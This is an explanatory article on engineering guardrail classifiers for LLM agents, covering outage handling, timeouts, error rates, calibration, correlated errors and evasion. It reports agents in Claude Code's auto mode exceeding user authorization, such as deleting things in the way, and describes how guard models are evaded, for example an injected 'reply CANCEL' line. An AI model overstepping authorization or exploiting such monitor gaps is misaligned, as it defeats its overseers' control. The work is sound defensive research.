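The agent's model and the guardrail's model often share a provider, an account, a login key and a network connection, so their failures aren't independent. If every outage of the agent were also an outage of the guardrail, failing closed would serve 99.5% of requests instead of 99.4%, and failing open would leave 4,000 requests unchecked instead of 4,995. For a single guardrail, sharing infrastructure slightly improves both figures, because an unchecked message does no harm when the agent is down too.

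The assumption that failures are independent matters far more for a backup. Suppose the shop adds another guardrail model that is also available 99.5% of the time. If the two fail independently, both are down for 0.005 × 0.005 of requests, or 25 in a million. If both depend on the same service and fail together, both are down for 5,000 in a million, the same as without a backup.

Rate limits cause another kind of shared failure. When the agent and the guardrail share one account's limit, heavy traffic can exhaust it for both. If the guardrail's calls are refused first, the application loses its check when it has the most customers. A guardrail that is down 0.5% of the time misses 1.5% of requests, or 15,000 in a million, if traffic is three times the average whenever it fails.

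### Which choice suits which check?

The homework check should fail open. A missed homework request costs a cent, nearly all the customers a block would affect are innocent, and the shop's other safeguards, such as requiring a login, still work. Cloud providers can make a similar argument for a general filter, since they don't know what each application does and an outage would stop all of them if the filter failed closed.

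Suppose the shop also adds a guardrail that checks whether the customer requested the cancellation before `cancel_order` runs. This guardrail should fail closed, because a mistaken cancellation is hard to undo and only a small share of customers need the tool at any moment.

A guardrail failure is easier to notice when the system fails closed. Customers complain within minutes when the support agent stops working, whereas a business that fails open may take weeks to discover that its guardrail is calling a retired model name. Alerts on missing verdicts can make up for much of this difference.

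Forbidden messages may also be more likely than others to get no verdict. In the protein experiment, for example, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to judge far more toxin stand-ins than harmless sequences. A guardrail that fails open on refusals would be weakest against the inputs it was built to stop. People trying to get past the check also have a reason to look for times when it isn't working. The estimate of 45 extra misses treats outages as random, so it could be far too low.

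Blocking can also do harm. A customer who can't cancel an order before it ships receives a parcel they don't want. If an agent helps people in an emergency, giving no answer could be worse than giving an unchecked one. A shop that fails closed should offer another way to get help, such as a phone number. It should also tell the customer that the service is temporarily unavailable, because a standard refusal would suggest that they had asked for something forbidden.

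If the shop fails open, the unchecked message can stay in the conversation history after the outage ends. The application sends that history to the model again on every later turn, which is why OpenAI advises adding a message to it only after the guardrails pass. If the guardrail reads only the latest message, it will never check the earlier one unless the application marks that message and retries the check.

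### How long to wait, and when to retry

The timeout can cause more missing verdicts than outages do. In Park and colleagues' test, half the checks finished within 0.67 seconds, but 5% took longer than about 2.4 seconds. A shop with the same guardrail and a 2.4-second timeout would lose the verdict on 50,000 of every million requests, ten times as many as in the outage example. With a ten-second timeout, it would lose far fewer, but customers with the slowest checks would wait ten seconds and might then be turned away.

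The developer should therefore choose the timeout together with the rule for what happens after it. If the check fails open, a short timeout keeps the chat fast but lets some messages through unchecked. If it fails closed, a short timeout rejects customers whose check would have passed a second later. Vstorm's *Async Guardrails*, the documentation for an add-on to the Pydantic AI library, shows a five-second timeout in its example without specifying whether the request continues after a timeout. Anyone who uses such a setting should test it with a deliberately slow check.

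A retry helps when the cause of the failure is likely to be temporary. If 5% of calls are too slow and each retry has an independent 5% chance of being slow, one retry cuts the missing verdicts from 50,000 to 2,500 per million. The assumption of independence holds reasonably well if one overloaded machine caused the delay. It fails if the message is so long that the model is slow every time. In an hour-long outage, the retry only doubles the wait.

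Guardrails AI's *LLM Error Handling and Retries* describes a more persistent approach. Its library, which is unrelated to OpenAI's despite the name, retries a call after connection errors, timeouts, rate limits and replies with the wrong structure. It uses exponential backoff, making each pause longer than the last until the pause reaches 60 seconds. If the pauses started at one second and doubled each time, the sixth retry would begin after 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63 seconds of waiting. That delay suits a program that labels old messages overnight, but few customers would wait that long for a chat reply.

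For a live check, one retry with a fixed total time limit is usually enough. The developer should also check whether the provider's client library already retries. If the library makes three attempts per call and the application also tries three times, a single message can cause nine requests to a provider that may already be overloaded.

Retrying an input guardrail in the TypeScript SDK requires a new run. OpenAI's *Running agents* explains that resuming from the failed run's saved state doesn't trigger the input guardrails again, so a developer who resumes that way unintentionally lets the message through. Under parallel execution, the first attempt may already have cancelled an order or sent an email, and a new run could repeat that action. Output guardrails are easier to retry because the saved state contains the finished reply, so the main model doesn't have to write it again.

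### A second provider or a simpler check

A guardrail model from another provider protects against an outage at the usual one. It needs its own tests, because the same policy can work quite differently on another model. Park and colleagues ran PolicyGuard's policy unchanged on four models:

| Guardrail model | Sensitive prompts stopped | Harmless prompts wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 3.0% |
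| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% |

During an outage, even the Llama model would stop nearly two thirds of the sensitive prompts. That would be better than failing open, which lets them all through, but worse than failing closed, which blocks them all. All four models ran on Amazon's Bedrock service, so a company that copied the whole arrangement would lose all of them if Bedrock failed.

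A simple rule on the shop's own server still works when the network is down. *Running agents* includes a fallback for the homework guardrail that searches for "solve for x" or "math homework". It would miss "Can you solve 2x + 3 = 11 for me?", which contains neither phrase.

The sample's fallback guardrail calls the guardrail model again and runs the keyword search only if that call finishes without a verdict. If the provider is down, the call throws another error and the search never runs. For the rule to work in an outage, the developer has to catch the error from the model call and run the search there. The sample also replaces the guardrail on the agent object. In a server that reuses the object, later customers would keep getting the fallback after the outage ended, unless the code restored the original.

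### Read-only operation and a queue for people

The shop can keep the support agent running but disable the tools that change anything. Customers can still ask where a parcel is or how returns work, while `cancel_order` returns a message that cancellations are temporarily unavailable. For most shops, this is probably the best response to a long outage, because it limits unchecked messages to harmless uses. As with tools that start before the verdict, it works only if the shop has correctly identified which tools change something.

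Cancellations can also go to a person. OpenAI's approval mechanism lets the application store the paused run and resume it once that person decides. The queue is short on average but uneven. At 1,000 messages a day, a guardrail that is down 0.5% of the time leaves an average of five messages a day without a verdict. If a month's downtime comes all at once, it lasts about 3.6 hours and affects about 150 messages. If one in ten of those is a cancellation, 15 go into the queue.

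The reviewer has to read the customer's message as well as the order number, because resuming the run doesn't rerun the input guardrail. The tool should check the order's status before it acts, because the order may have shipped in the meantime. The queue also needs a separate rule for nights and holidays, when nobody is there to approve anything.

### Code that keeps three outcomes apart

A true-or-false value can't represent a missing verdict, so the code below uses three outcomes. It omits imports and assumes both guardrail models return a `Verdict` schema with a true-or-false `forbidden` field.

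```python
class Outcome(Enum):
    ALLOWED = "allowed"
    BLOCKED = "blocked"
    NO_VERDICT = "no verdict"

async def judge(checker, text) -> Outcome:
    for attempt in range(2):
        try:
            result = await asyncio.wait_for(
                Runner.run(checker, text), timeout=1.5)
        except (TimeoutError, APIConnectionError, InternalServerError):
            continue                     # this may pass, so try once more
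        except Exception:
            return Outcome.NO_VERDICT    # a retry is unlikely to help
        verdict = result.final_output
        if not isinstance(verdict, Verdict):
            return Outcome.NO_VERDICT
        return Outcome.BLOCKED if verdict.forbidden else Outcome.ALLOWED
    return Outcome.NO_VERDICT

@input_guardrail(run_in_parallel=False)
async def homework_guardrail(ctx, agent, input):
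    outcome = await judge(homework_checker, input)
    return GuardrailFunctionOutput(
        output_info=outcome.value,
        tripwire_triggered=outcome is Outcome.BLOCKED,
    )

@function_tool
async def cancel_order(ctx: RunContextWrapper, order_id: int) -> str:
    request = f"Order {order_id}. Customer wrote: {ctx.context.message}"
    outcome = await judge(cancellation_checker, request)
    if outcome is Outcome.ALLOWED:
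        return await shop.cancel(order_id)
    if outcome is Outcome.BLOCKED:
        return "Not cancelled. The customer did not ask for this."
    return "Not cancelled. Ask the customer to try again in an hour."
```

The `judge` function makes at most two attempts of up to 1.5 seconds each, so it adds no more than about three seconds. It retries after timeouts, connection failures and server errors. `except Exception` catches rate limits, expired keys, retired model names and unreadable replies, which count as no verdict without a retry. It also catches programming mistakes, so a real version should record the error before returning.

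The homework guardrail fails open because its tripwire triggers only on `BLOCKED`, while the cancellation tool fails closed because it cancels only on `ALLOWED`. If a developer later adds a fourth outcome, such as `UNCLEAR`, the guardrail will let the request through and the tool won't cancel, which is probably right for both.

The tool's last line is an instruction to the main agent, which reads the result and writes the reply. If that line were only "Not cancelled", the agent might call the tool again immediately, and the customer would wait another three seconds for the same result.

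## How often is the verdict wrong?

A guardrail model can be wrong in two ways: a miss allows an input the policy forbids, and a false alarm blocks one it permits. Each kind of error has its own rate:

```
miss rate        = misses / all forbidden inputs
false-alarm rate = false alarms / all permitted inputs
```

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, combines the two kinds of error, so you can't work out the rate of either from it. If 0.5% of a shop's messages ask for homework help, a guardrail that allows everything is 99.5% accurate but useless, because it blocks none of those requests.

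Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *One Word Opens the Gate*, report the two rates separately for six small open models. Four of these have between 151 and 421 million parameters and return only probabilities for a fixed set of answers, and the other two are general models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The three public test sets cover prompt injection (text that tries to give a model new instructions), jailbreaks and toxic messages. Half of each set is forbidden, so a coin toss would be 50% accurate. The models managed between 36% and 72%. Some of the results were:

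| Model | Test set | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA-TD | Prompt injection | 60.8% | 76.8% | 1.5% |
| von | Prompt injection | 61.8% | 33.0% | 43.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Prompt injection | 49.7% | 0.7% | 100.0% |
| LAYA-ML | Jailbreaks | 36.4% | 91.7% | 35.6% |
| LAYA-ML | Toxic messages | 47.1% | 9.6% | 96.1% |

LAYA-TD and von have nearly the same accuracy, but LAYA-TD lets through most of what it should stop, while von blocks almost half of what it should allow. Across the three test sets, LAYA-TD allowed 61% to 77% of the forbidden inputs, and Qwen2.5-1.5B blocked 97% to 100% of the permitted ones. When Qwen missed only 0.7% of forbidden messages, it also blocked every permitted one. LAYA-ML switched between too lenient and too strict from one test set to another, so a developer can't assume that a model that was too lenient on one policy will be too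 lenient on the next.

### Results for larger models

Larger models do considerably better. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) combined seven public safety test sets into about 1,400 items, roughly half of them harmful, and asked each model whether to flag each item.

| Model | Accuracy | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86.4% | 8.7% | 18.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 85.6% | 19.4% | 9.7% |
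| GPT-4.1 mini | 84.7% | 24.9% | 5.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.7% | 7.5% | 27.2% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.8% | 54.1% | 9.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.6% | 7.7% | 84.8% |

The top four models are within four percentage points of each other in accuracy, but GPT-4.1 mini misses three times as many harmful items as Gemma and raises about a fifth as many false alarms. Some of the harmless items were written to look harmful, so false-alarm rates should be lower on ordinary shop messages.

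Hu also tested four models trained specifically as guards. All four raised fewer false alarms than the average general model, but Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of the harmful items and Google's ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, and the test covered many more.

Guards trained on conversations have the same problem when they judge what an agent does. In *Benchmarks for Trajectory Safety Evaluation and Diagnosis in OpenClaw and Codex* (2026), Llama Guard 3 caught 40% of one agent system's unsafe runs and 10% of another's. Qwen3.5, a general model with 397 billion parameters, caught 88% and 79%. *StepGuard* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 judged recorded agent runs with an average accuracy of 83.0% across three benchmarks, ranging from 65.9% to 91.8%. Qwen3-Guard, a trained guard with 8 billion parameters, averaged 54.7%.

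*OSGuard* (2026) tested how well models classify single actions by agents that operate a computer's screen as allowed, unrelated to the task, or unsafe. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored highest, at 79.9%, and made no mistakes on ordinary actions. But when an action was unsafe only because of the state of the task, no model scored above 0.48 out of 1.

A guardrail can be much more accurate when its question is narrow and has clear answers. One check in OpenAI's Guardrails library tests whether an agent's tool calls serve the user's request. In a typical violation, an agent asked to schedule a meeting also fetches the user's bank accounts. OpenAI's *Prompt Injection Detection* reports that, with the false-alarm rate held at 1%, GPT-5 caught 99.8% of the violations and the much cheaper GPT-4.1 mini caught 98.6%. These are a vendor's figures for its own product, and violations like the bank-account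 example are easy to recognize.

### From 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on new ones

A guard's score on a public test set may not carry over to the shop's messages. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten open guard models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 1,445 prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, 85.3%. It was right on 91.0% of the prompts from public collections, but on only 33.8% of the 145 new prompts written for the study. Many of the new prompts placed a harmful request in a plausible professional setting.

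With 145 prompts, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, far too small to explain a fall of 57. Qwen3Guard may have seen the public prompts, or similar ones, during training. Young considers this likely enough to warn about but says the data can't prove it. The new prompts may also be harder, since their author chose styles that seemed likely to succeed.

Part of the fall for some other models comes from the mix of prompts. Of the 145 new ones, 135 were harmful, while the public ones included hundreds of harmless messages. Llama Guard 3 8B dropped from 51.1% to 24.8%. But over the whole test it caught only 21.8% of harmful prompts and correctly allowed 97.3% of harmless ones, so on the new mix one would expect

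```
(135 x 0.218 + 10 x 0.973) / 145 = 0.27
```

or 27%, even if the new prompts were no harder for it at all. This doesn't rescue Qwen3Guard, which caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts overall and would have scored above 80% on the new mix.

The mix also affects which model comes out ahead. Young ranks the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 above the 8-billion one, 59.9% to 48.4%, and suggests that smaller guards may generalize better. But the small one blocked 36% of the harmless prompts and the large one under 3%. In a shop where 0.5% of messages are forbidden, those rates would make the small model right 64% of the time and the large one 97%. (The large one would also let most forbidden messages through, so the shop shouldn't want either.)

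The error rate also depends on how an application handles missing verdicts. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 5B had the smallest drop on the new prompts, from 56.2% to 49.7%. Over the whole test, it blocked 49.9% of harmful prompts and allowed 12.5%. It presumably gave no usable verdict on the other 38% or so, and Young found that it sometimes answered the prompt instead of judging it. It would therefore stop 87.5% of harmful prompts in an application that fails closed and 49.9% in one that fails open.

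### When harmless text changes the verdict

A guardrail model often reads earlier messages or text that the application has looked up, as well as the customer's latest message. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how such text affects the verdicts of three versions of Llama Guard and OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Each guardrail judged 6,795 harmful requests twice, once without added text and once with the five Wikipedia passages that a search engine ranked as most relevant. The passages were harmless, so the verdict should have stayed the same.

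The verdict changed in 10.9% of cases on average, with rates for individual models from 3% to 24%. On average, 72% of the changes turned a right verdict into a wrong one. The researchers repeated the test with guardrails that judged replies, using 54,179 replies from eight models. In that test, 8.4% of the verdicts changed. People labelled a sample of 150 of these changes and found that 64% made the verdict worse.

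A single passage caused most of the changes in verdict, and using up to ten caused few more. Passages picked at random also changed verdicts, less often than relevant ones for three of the five input guardrails but more often for the other two. Neither a prompt written to account for the extra context nor a setting that made the model reason for longer helped much.

The obvious response is to give the guardrail model less to read. Anthropic had some success with this in the "auto mode" of Claude Code, its programming agent, where a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier did better on a test of real unwanted actions when it saw only the user's messages and the tool calls than when it also saw the agent's own messages and the results of its tools. With only the tool calls, it missed the fewest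 unwanted actions, but it blocked actions the user had plainly asked for. Similarly, the guardrail in front of `cancel_order` needs the customer's words to recognize an unwanted cancellation, but it doesn't need the product page the agent looked at earlier.

Language is another source of variation. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.9 million responses to harmful prompts in ten languages, from 61 combinations of a model and its settings. It measures whether the main models themselves refused, so the results apply to separate guardrail models only by analogy. OpenAI's models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese, but 22 of the 61 combinations were least safe in English, including all 16 that used xAI's Grok. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English prompts and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. A shop that sells in Thailand therefore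 can't tell from its English tests whether its Thai miss rate is higher or lower. It should test in Thai and run each message several times, because the models' answers in less widely used languages varied more between attempts.

The wording of the guardrail's own prompt also matters, much more for some models than others. Across the seven prompt templates Young tried, Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by one percentage point, while that of the smaller ShieldGemma ranged from 48.6% to 69.3%. Hu offered the models two options, (A) to flag and (B) not to flag, and then swapped the letters. In 4 of 12 combinations of model and test set, the model's errors switched from mostly false alarms to mostly misses, or the reverse. Azizi and colleagues found that a rule stated as a negation, such as "the destination host does not end in" the company's address, could make a guardrail stop blocking anything.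 When a developer changes the wording of a policy, even to improve it, the old test results no longer apply.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

A guardrail that catches most forbidden requests and blocks few permitted ones can still be wrong most of the times it blocks a request. Suppose that 0.5% of 1,000,000 requests are forbidden, and that the guardrail blocks 90% of those and 2% of the permitted ones. It then blocks 4,500 forbidden requests and 19,900 permitted ones, so about 82% of its blocks are wrong.

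```
forbidden requests:   1,000,000 x 0.005 =   5,000
correct blocks:           5,000 x 0.90  =   4,500
misses:                   5,000 - 4,500 =     500

permitted requests:   1,000,000 - 5,000 = 995,000
false alarms:           995,000 x 0.02  =  19,900

share of blocks that are correct:  4,500 / (4,500 + 19,900) = 18.4%
```

More than four out of five blocked customers did nothing wrong. There are 199 permitted requests for every forbidden one, so wrongly blocking even a small share of the permitted requests produces more wrong blocks than correct ones. Statisticians call the share of forbidden requests the base rate. On a test set where half the messages are forbidden, 97.8% of the same guardrail's blocks would be correct. Most published test sets have a base rate closer to that than to the rate in a shop's chat.

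Overall accuracy isn't a useful measure here either. This guardrail is right on 97.96% of requests, while a guardrail that allows everything is right on 99.5%.

Catching more forbidden requests barely raises the share of blocks that are correct. If the guardrail caught all 5,000, the share would rise only to 20.1%. Halving the false-alarm rate to 1% instead would raise it to 31.1%. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.45% for half the blocks to be correct.

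At 1 cent per homework request, the 4,500 correct blocks save the shop $45, which is less than a quarter of a cent for each of the 19,900 false alarms. A customer who can't get an answer about a missing parcel surely costs the shop more than that, so this guardrail does more harm than good, even before counting the cost of the checks. The same rates might be acceptable for a forbidden request that could make somebody lose an order.

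False alarms add up over repeated checks, as delays do. For an agent that makes 100 tool calls in a session, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per call gives a 33% chance of at least one wrong block, assuming the errors are independent.

### Moving the threshold

If the guardrail model returns a score, the developer can trade misses for false alarms by changing the cutoff above which the guardrail blocks. The table continues the example with invented but plausible rates.

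| Block when the score is above | Correct blocks | Misses | False alarms | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4,850 | 150 | 59,700 | 7.5% |
| 0.50 | 4,500 | 500 | 19,900 | 18.4% |
| 0.80 | 3,750 | 1,250 | 3,980 | 48.5% |
| 0.95 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 995 | 71.5% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.80 adds 750 misses and removes 15,920 false alarms, or about 21 for each extra miss. The change is worthwhile if a miss does less harm than 21 false alarms. Raising it again to 0.95 removes only about 2.4 false alarms for each extra miss. The shop would make both changes when checking for homework requests, but might make neither when checking for unwanted cancellations.

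The score doesn't need the same cutoff everywhere. The guard in *YuFeng-XGuard* (2026), for example, uses a cutoff of 0.5 for users' prompts and 0.8 for the model's replies.

Hu writes the same trade-off as a formula for comparing models:

```
cost per request = (1 - p) x false-alarm rate + p x L x miss rate
p = the share of forbidden requests
L = the harm of one miss, counted in false alarms
```

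When misses and false alarms do equal harm and at most 5% of content is harmful, OLMo has the lowest expected harm from errors of the six open models, even though it misses more than half of the harmful content. At 5%, its expected harm is 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the far more accurate Qwen2.5-32B and 0.05 for no guardrail. A guardrail for rare events therefore makes sense only if a miss is much worse than a false alarm, or if the guardrail's false-alarm rate is very low.

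Some models' scores leave the developer little room to adjust the cutoff. In OpenAI's test of another guardrail that calls a model, on 4,000 conversations, the default GPT-4.1 mini caught none of the violations when the false-alarm rate had to stay at 1%, while GPT-4.1 caught all of them. At a looser setting, GPT-4.1 mini caught 90%, with a false-alarm rate of about 3%. It probably gave its highest score to many conversations, including more than 1% of the permitted ones, and no cutoff can separate conversations with the same score.

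The same is true of guards that reason before giving a verdict. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* reports that 99.8% of one such guard's scores were practically zero or one. When false alarms were limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its ability to catch harmful inputs.

### Can the model's confidence pick out its wrong verdicts?

If the guardrail model were unsure whenever it was wrong, the shop could send the unsure cases to a person. Two properties matter for this, and a model can have one without the other.

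One property is calibration, which means that the model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts verdicts into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of the group. With two groups and 1,000 verdicts:

```
600 verdicts with confidence 0.95, of which 85% are right:  gap 0.10
400 verdicts with confidence 0.70, of which 65% are right:  gap 0.05
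calibration error = 0.6 x 0.10 + 0.4 x 0.05 = 0.08
```

All six open general models in Hu's study were overconfident, with calibration errors from about 0.13 to 0.37. A simple repair called temperature scaling reduced the error to between a third and a sixth of its former size. It converts the model's confidence into log-odds (the logarithm of the probability divided by its opposite), divides them by one number fitted on labelled examples, and converts the result back. The best number was 2.7 for OLMo and 9.0 for Llama 3.1:

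```
confidence 0.99        =  log-odds 4.60
4.60 / 2.7 = 1.70      =  confidence 0.85
4.60 / 9.0 = 0.51      =  confidence 0.62
```

So when Llama gives a verdict with 99% confidence, the corrected confidence is about 62%. The division moves every score toward 50% without moving any across it, so the verdicts, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate don't change.

The repair is only valid for traffic like the labelled examples. Suppose that half of those examples were forbidden, and that after the repair a score of 0.9 really did mean a 90% chance that the message was forbidden. In the shop, where 0.5% of messages are forbidden, it would mean something quite different:

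```
odds in the test set:   0.9 / 0.1           = 9
odds in the shop:       9 x (0.005 / 0.995) = 0.045
chance it is forbidden: 0.045 / 1.045       = 4.3%
```

This assumes that the shop's forbidden messages resemble the forbidden messages in the test, and that its permitted messages resemble the permitted ones. The shop should either fit the number on its own traffic or correct for the base rate in this way.

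The other property, which a review queue needs, is that wrong verdicts tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Hu calculated what the error rate would be on the remaining items if the least confident half went to a person. For Qwen2.5-32B, it fell from 13.6% to 4.4%, and for Gemma from 17.3% to 8.4%. For OLMo, it was still 24.7%, although OLMo's confidence was among the best calibrated. Temperature scaling can't improve these results because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

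The probabilities of the verdict words were better at ranking verdicts by how likely they were to be wrong than the confidence score from 1 to 10 that the model wrote. The written score was better calibrated, and it is still of some use to a developer whose provider hides the probabilities.

Few teams could review half their messages. *UniGuard* (2026) tests a more realistic rule, in which a small guard decides at least 80% of cases itself and defers the rest to a person or a stronger model. The test sets the confidence cutoff on one set of examples and applies it to another. A version of the guard trained without a special calibration step looked very accurate on the cases it decided, but those were the easy ones, and it deferred most of the others. Accuracy figures like this should be read alongside the share of cases they cover.

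Reviewing only low-confidence verdicts can't catch errors that the model makes with high confidence. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) therefore counts how often a guard is wrong while more than 90% confident. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, two of the most accurate guards in its comparison, had less reliable confidence than the guard the paper introduces. A team that plans to rely on confidence may do better with a slightly less accurate model.

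### Error rates in production

Companies rarely publish error rates from live systems, partly because someone has to label the traffic first. Anthropic has published them for Claude Code's auto mode. The classifier has two stages, both running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt, and the second reasons about whatever the first has flagged.

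| | Real tool calls by Anthropic staff (10,000) | Real unwanted actions (52) | Generated attempts to leak data (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Miss rate |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets more of the dangerous actions through, much as a higher threshold would. The 52 unwanted actions come from real sessions in which the agent went beyond what the user had authorized, for example by deleting something that seemed to be in the way. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

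In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the dangerous action but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) hasn't asked the agent to overwrite the project's history, but the classifier sometimes treated the request as permission to do so. Anthropic tried to fix this in the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. The guardrail in front of `cancel_order` will face the same problem when a customer writes "I don't want this anymore" about one item in an order of five.

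*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports a later test in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and each saw a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, a miss rate of 11%. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers were also working on projects that weren't their own.

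The classifier missed 12% of a set of artificial attacks by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, it missed 7%. Anthropic warns against treating the 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an independent test with a much worse result. The test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other, and auto mode missed 115 of 142 forbidden actions, or 81%. Some of the missed actions never reached the classifier, because auto mode allows certain actions without a check. Among the forbidden actions that did reach it, the miss rate was 70%. This is a second-hand account of a small test, but it fits Anthropic's explanation that the classifier has trouble judging what the user agreed to. Auto mode's miss rate depends on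 the actions measured, so a developer who quotes one should specify which actions it covers.

False alarms are better documented for Anthropic's classifiers against weapons-related requests. Anthropic reports that the first generation raised the share of harmless queries that Claude refused by 0.38 percentage points. Cunningham and colleagues report that the current system refuses 0.05% of production traffic, or 500 requests in a million. Even if every refusal were a mistake, there would be about a fortieth as many false alarms as in the shop's example.

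Auto mode's false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action would be more disruptive if each block ended the session, since about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto include at least one block. Instead, Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with a reason, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over. The shop can make its own false alarms less disruptive in a similar way, by asking a blocked customer whether the message is about an order and passing it to staff if it is.

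## What if one input misleads both the agent and its guardrail?

A forbidden request does harm only if the guardrail lets it through and the main agent then complies. Wang and colleagues define a successful jailbreak the same way. Multiplying the two failure rates gives the rate at which both fail only if the errors are independent, meaning the guardrail is no more likely to miss requests the agent complies with than other requests.

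The agent and its guardrail model probably don't make errors independently when they read the same text. Suppose a customer pastes in an email from the shop and asks why they received it. The email contains the line "To cancel your order, reply CANCEL 123." The agent may mistake that line for the customer's request and call `cancel_order`. The guardrail model may make the same mistake when it reads the chat to check whether the customer asked to cancel.

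Suppose the agent wrongly complies with 10% of forbidden requests and the guardrail misses 10% of them. Out of 10,000 forbidden requests:

```
agent complies:               10,000 x 0.10 = 1,000

independent errors:
guardrail misses 10% of them:  1,000 x 0.10 =   100    (1% get through)

shared errors:
guardrail misses 60% of them:  1,000 x 0.60 =   600    (6% get through)
```

The guardrail misses 1,000 requests in both cases. With shared errors, 600 of those misses fall on requests the agent complies with, and 400 fall on the 9,000 it would have refused anyway. In the worst case, all 1,000 misses fall on requests the agent complies with, so 10% of requests get through and the guardrail stops only those the agent would have refused without it.

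If a shop tests the two models separately, it finds in each of these cases that 10% of forbidden messages get past each model, so it can't tell the cases apart. To do that, it has to give both models the same forbidden messages and count how many get past both.

### How often do different models make the same mistake?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran this kind of joint test on checks for agents' actions. Several language models judged 560 forbidden actions, as did a layer of 174 fixed rules that search an action's text for patterns. Two of the judges, both Claude models, each missed 59 actions (10.5%). If their errors had been independent, they would have missed about 6 of the same actions, but they both missed 29. When one missed an action, the other missed it 49% of the time, not far from the 60% in the example.

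Judges from different companies also shared many errors. If referring an action to a person doesn't count as stopping it, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed to stop 55 actions. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed to stop 31 of those 55 (56%), compared with 14% of all the actions.

The fixed rules did much better as a second check. They missed 13.4% of all the actions and 12% (7 of 59) of those that one of the Claude judges missed. Together, the rules and that judge missed 1.3% of the actions, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent.

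That result probably overstates how well the rules work, because the rules and the test actions come from the same project, and its developers had added rules after some of the actions exposed gaps. The rules missed 46 of 87 actions in an area they weren't written for. On a set of risky commands from another team, the rules and the judges all missed most cases, and their errors overlapped much more. Yang says the main test detected no link between the rules' errors and the judges', but did not establish that they were independent.

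A check's own accuracy was also a poor predictor of how much it added to the other checks. An extra set of rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, but whichever three judges were used, it caught nothing that all three had missed.

Some of the overlap between judges comes from actions that are hard for any model to judge. Yang's estimates of that share range from 32% to 62%, depending on the measure of difficulty, and the data don't show what explains the rest.

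Studies of ordinary questions also find shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even if they came from different companies. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which used older models, the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the correlation among human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

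Shared errors also limit the benefit of taking a majority vote among several guardrail models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of legal questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 answered 98.4% of the questions correctly, but the vote often went to a wrong answer that many models gave.

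None of these studies measured the shop's combination of errors, in which the agent complies with an input and the guardrail misses it. The agent decides what to do, while the guardrail classifies what it reads, so their errors might overlap less than those of two judges answering the same question. The 60% is therefore only an illustration.

### A repair for deliberate evasion

Nobody in Yang's test was adjusting their input to get past the checks. In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, Kanwat (2026) tested deliberate evasion and could make each of five guardrail models clear at least 93% of the items it normally flagged. Even without evasion, the models missed 11% to 72% of the harmful items. Because Kanwat tested only the guardrails, the results don't show how often a main agent would then have complied.

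Kanwat also tried a repair on one of the five, a model with 3 billion parameters called Shieldstral. The repair trains the model to score a text no lower than its most harmful part. A copy of the original model supplies the scores to aim for:

```
target score = the highest of
    the original model's score for the whole text
    the original model's score for each part on its own
```

If one paragraph scores 0.95 on its own, harmless paragraphs around it should no longer lower the score. The target also includes the score for the whole text because some paragraphs are harmful only in combination.

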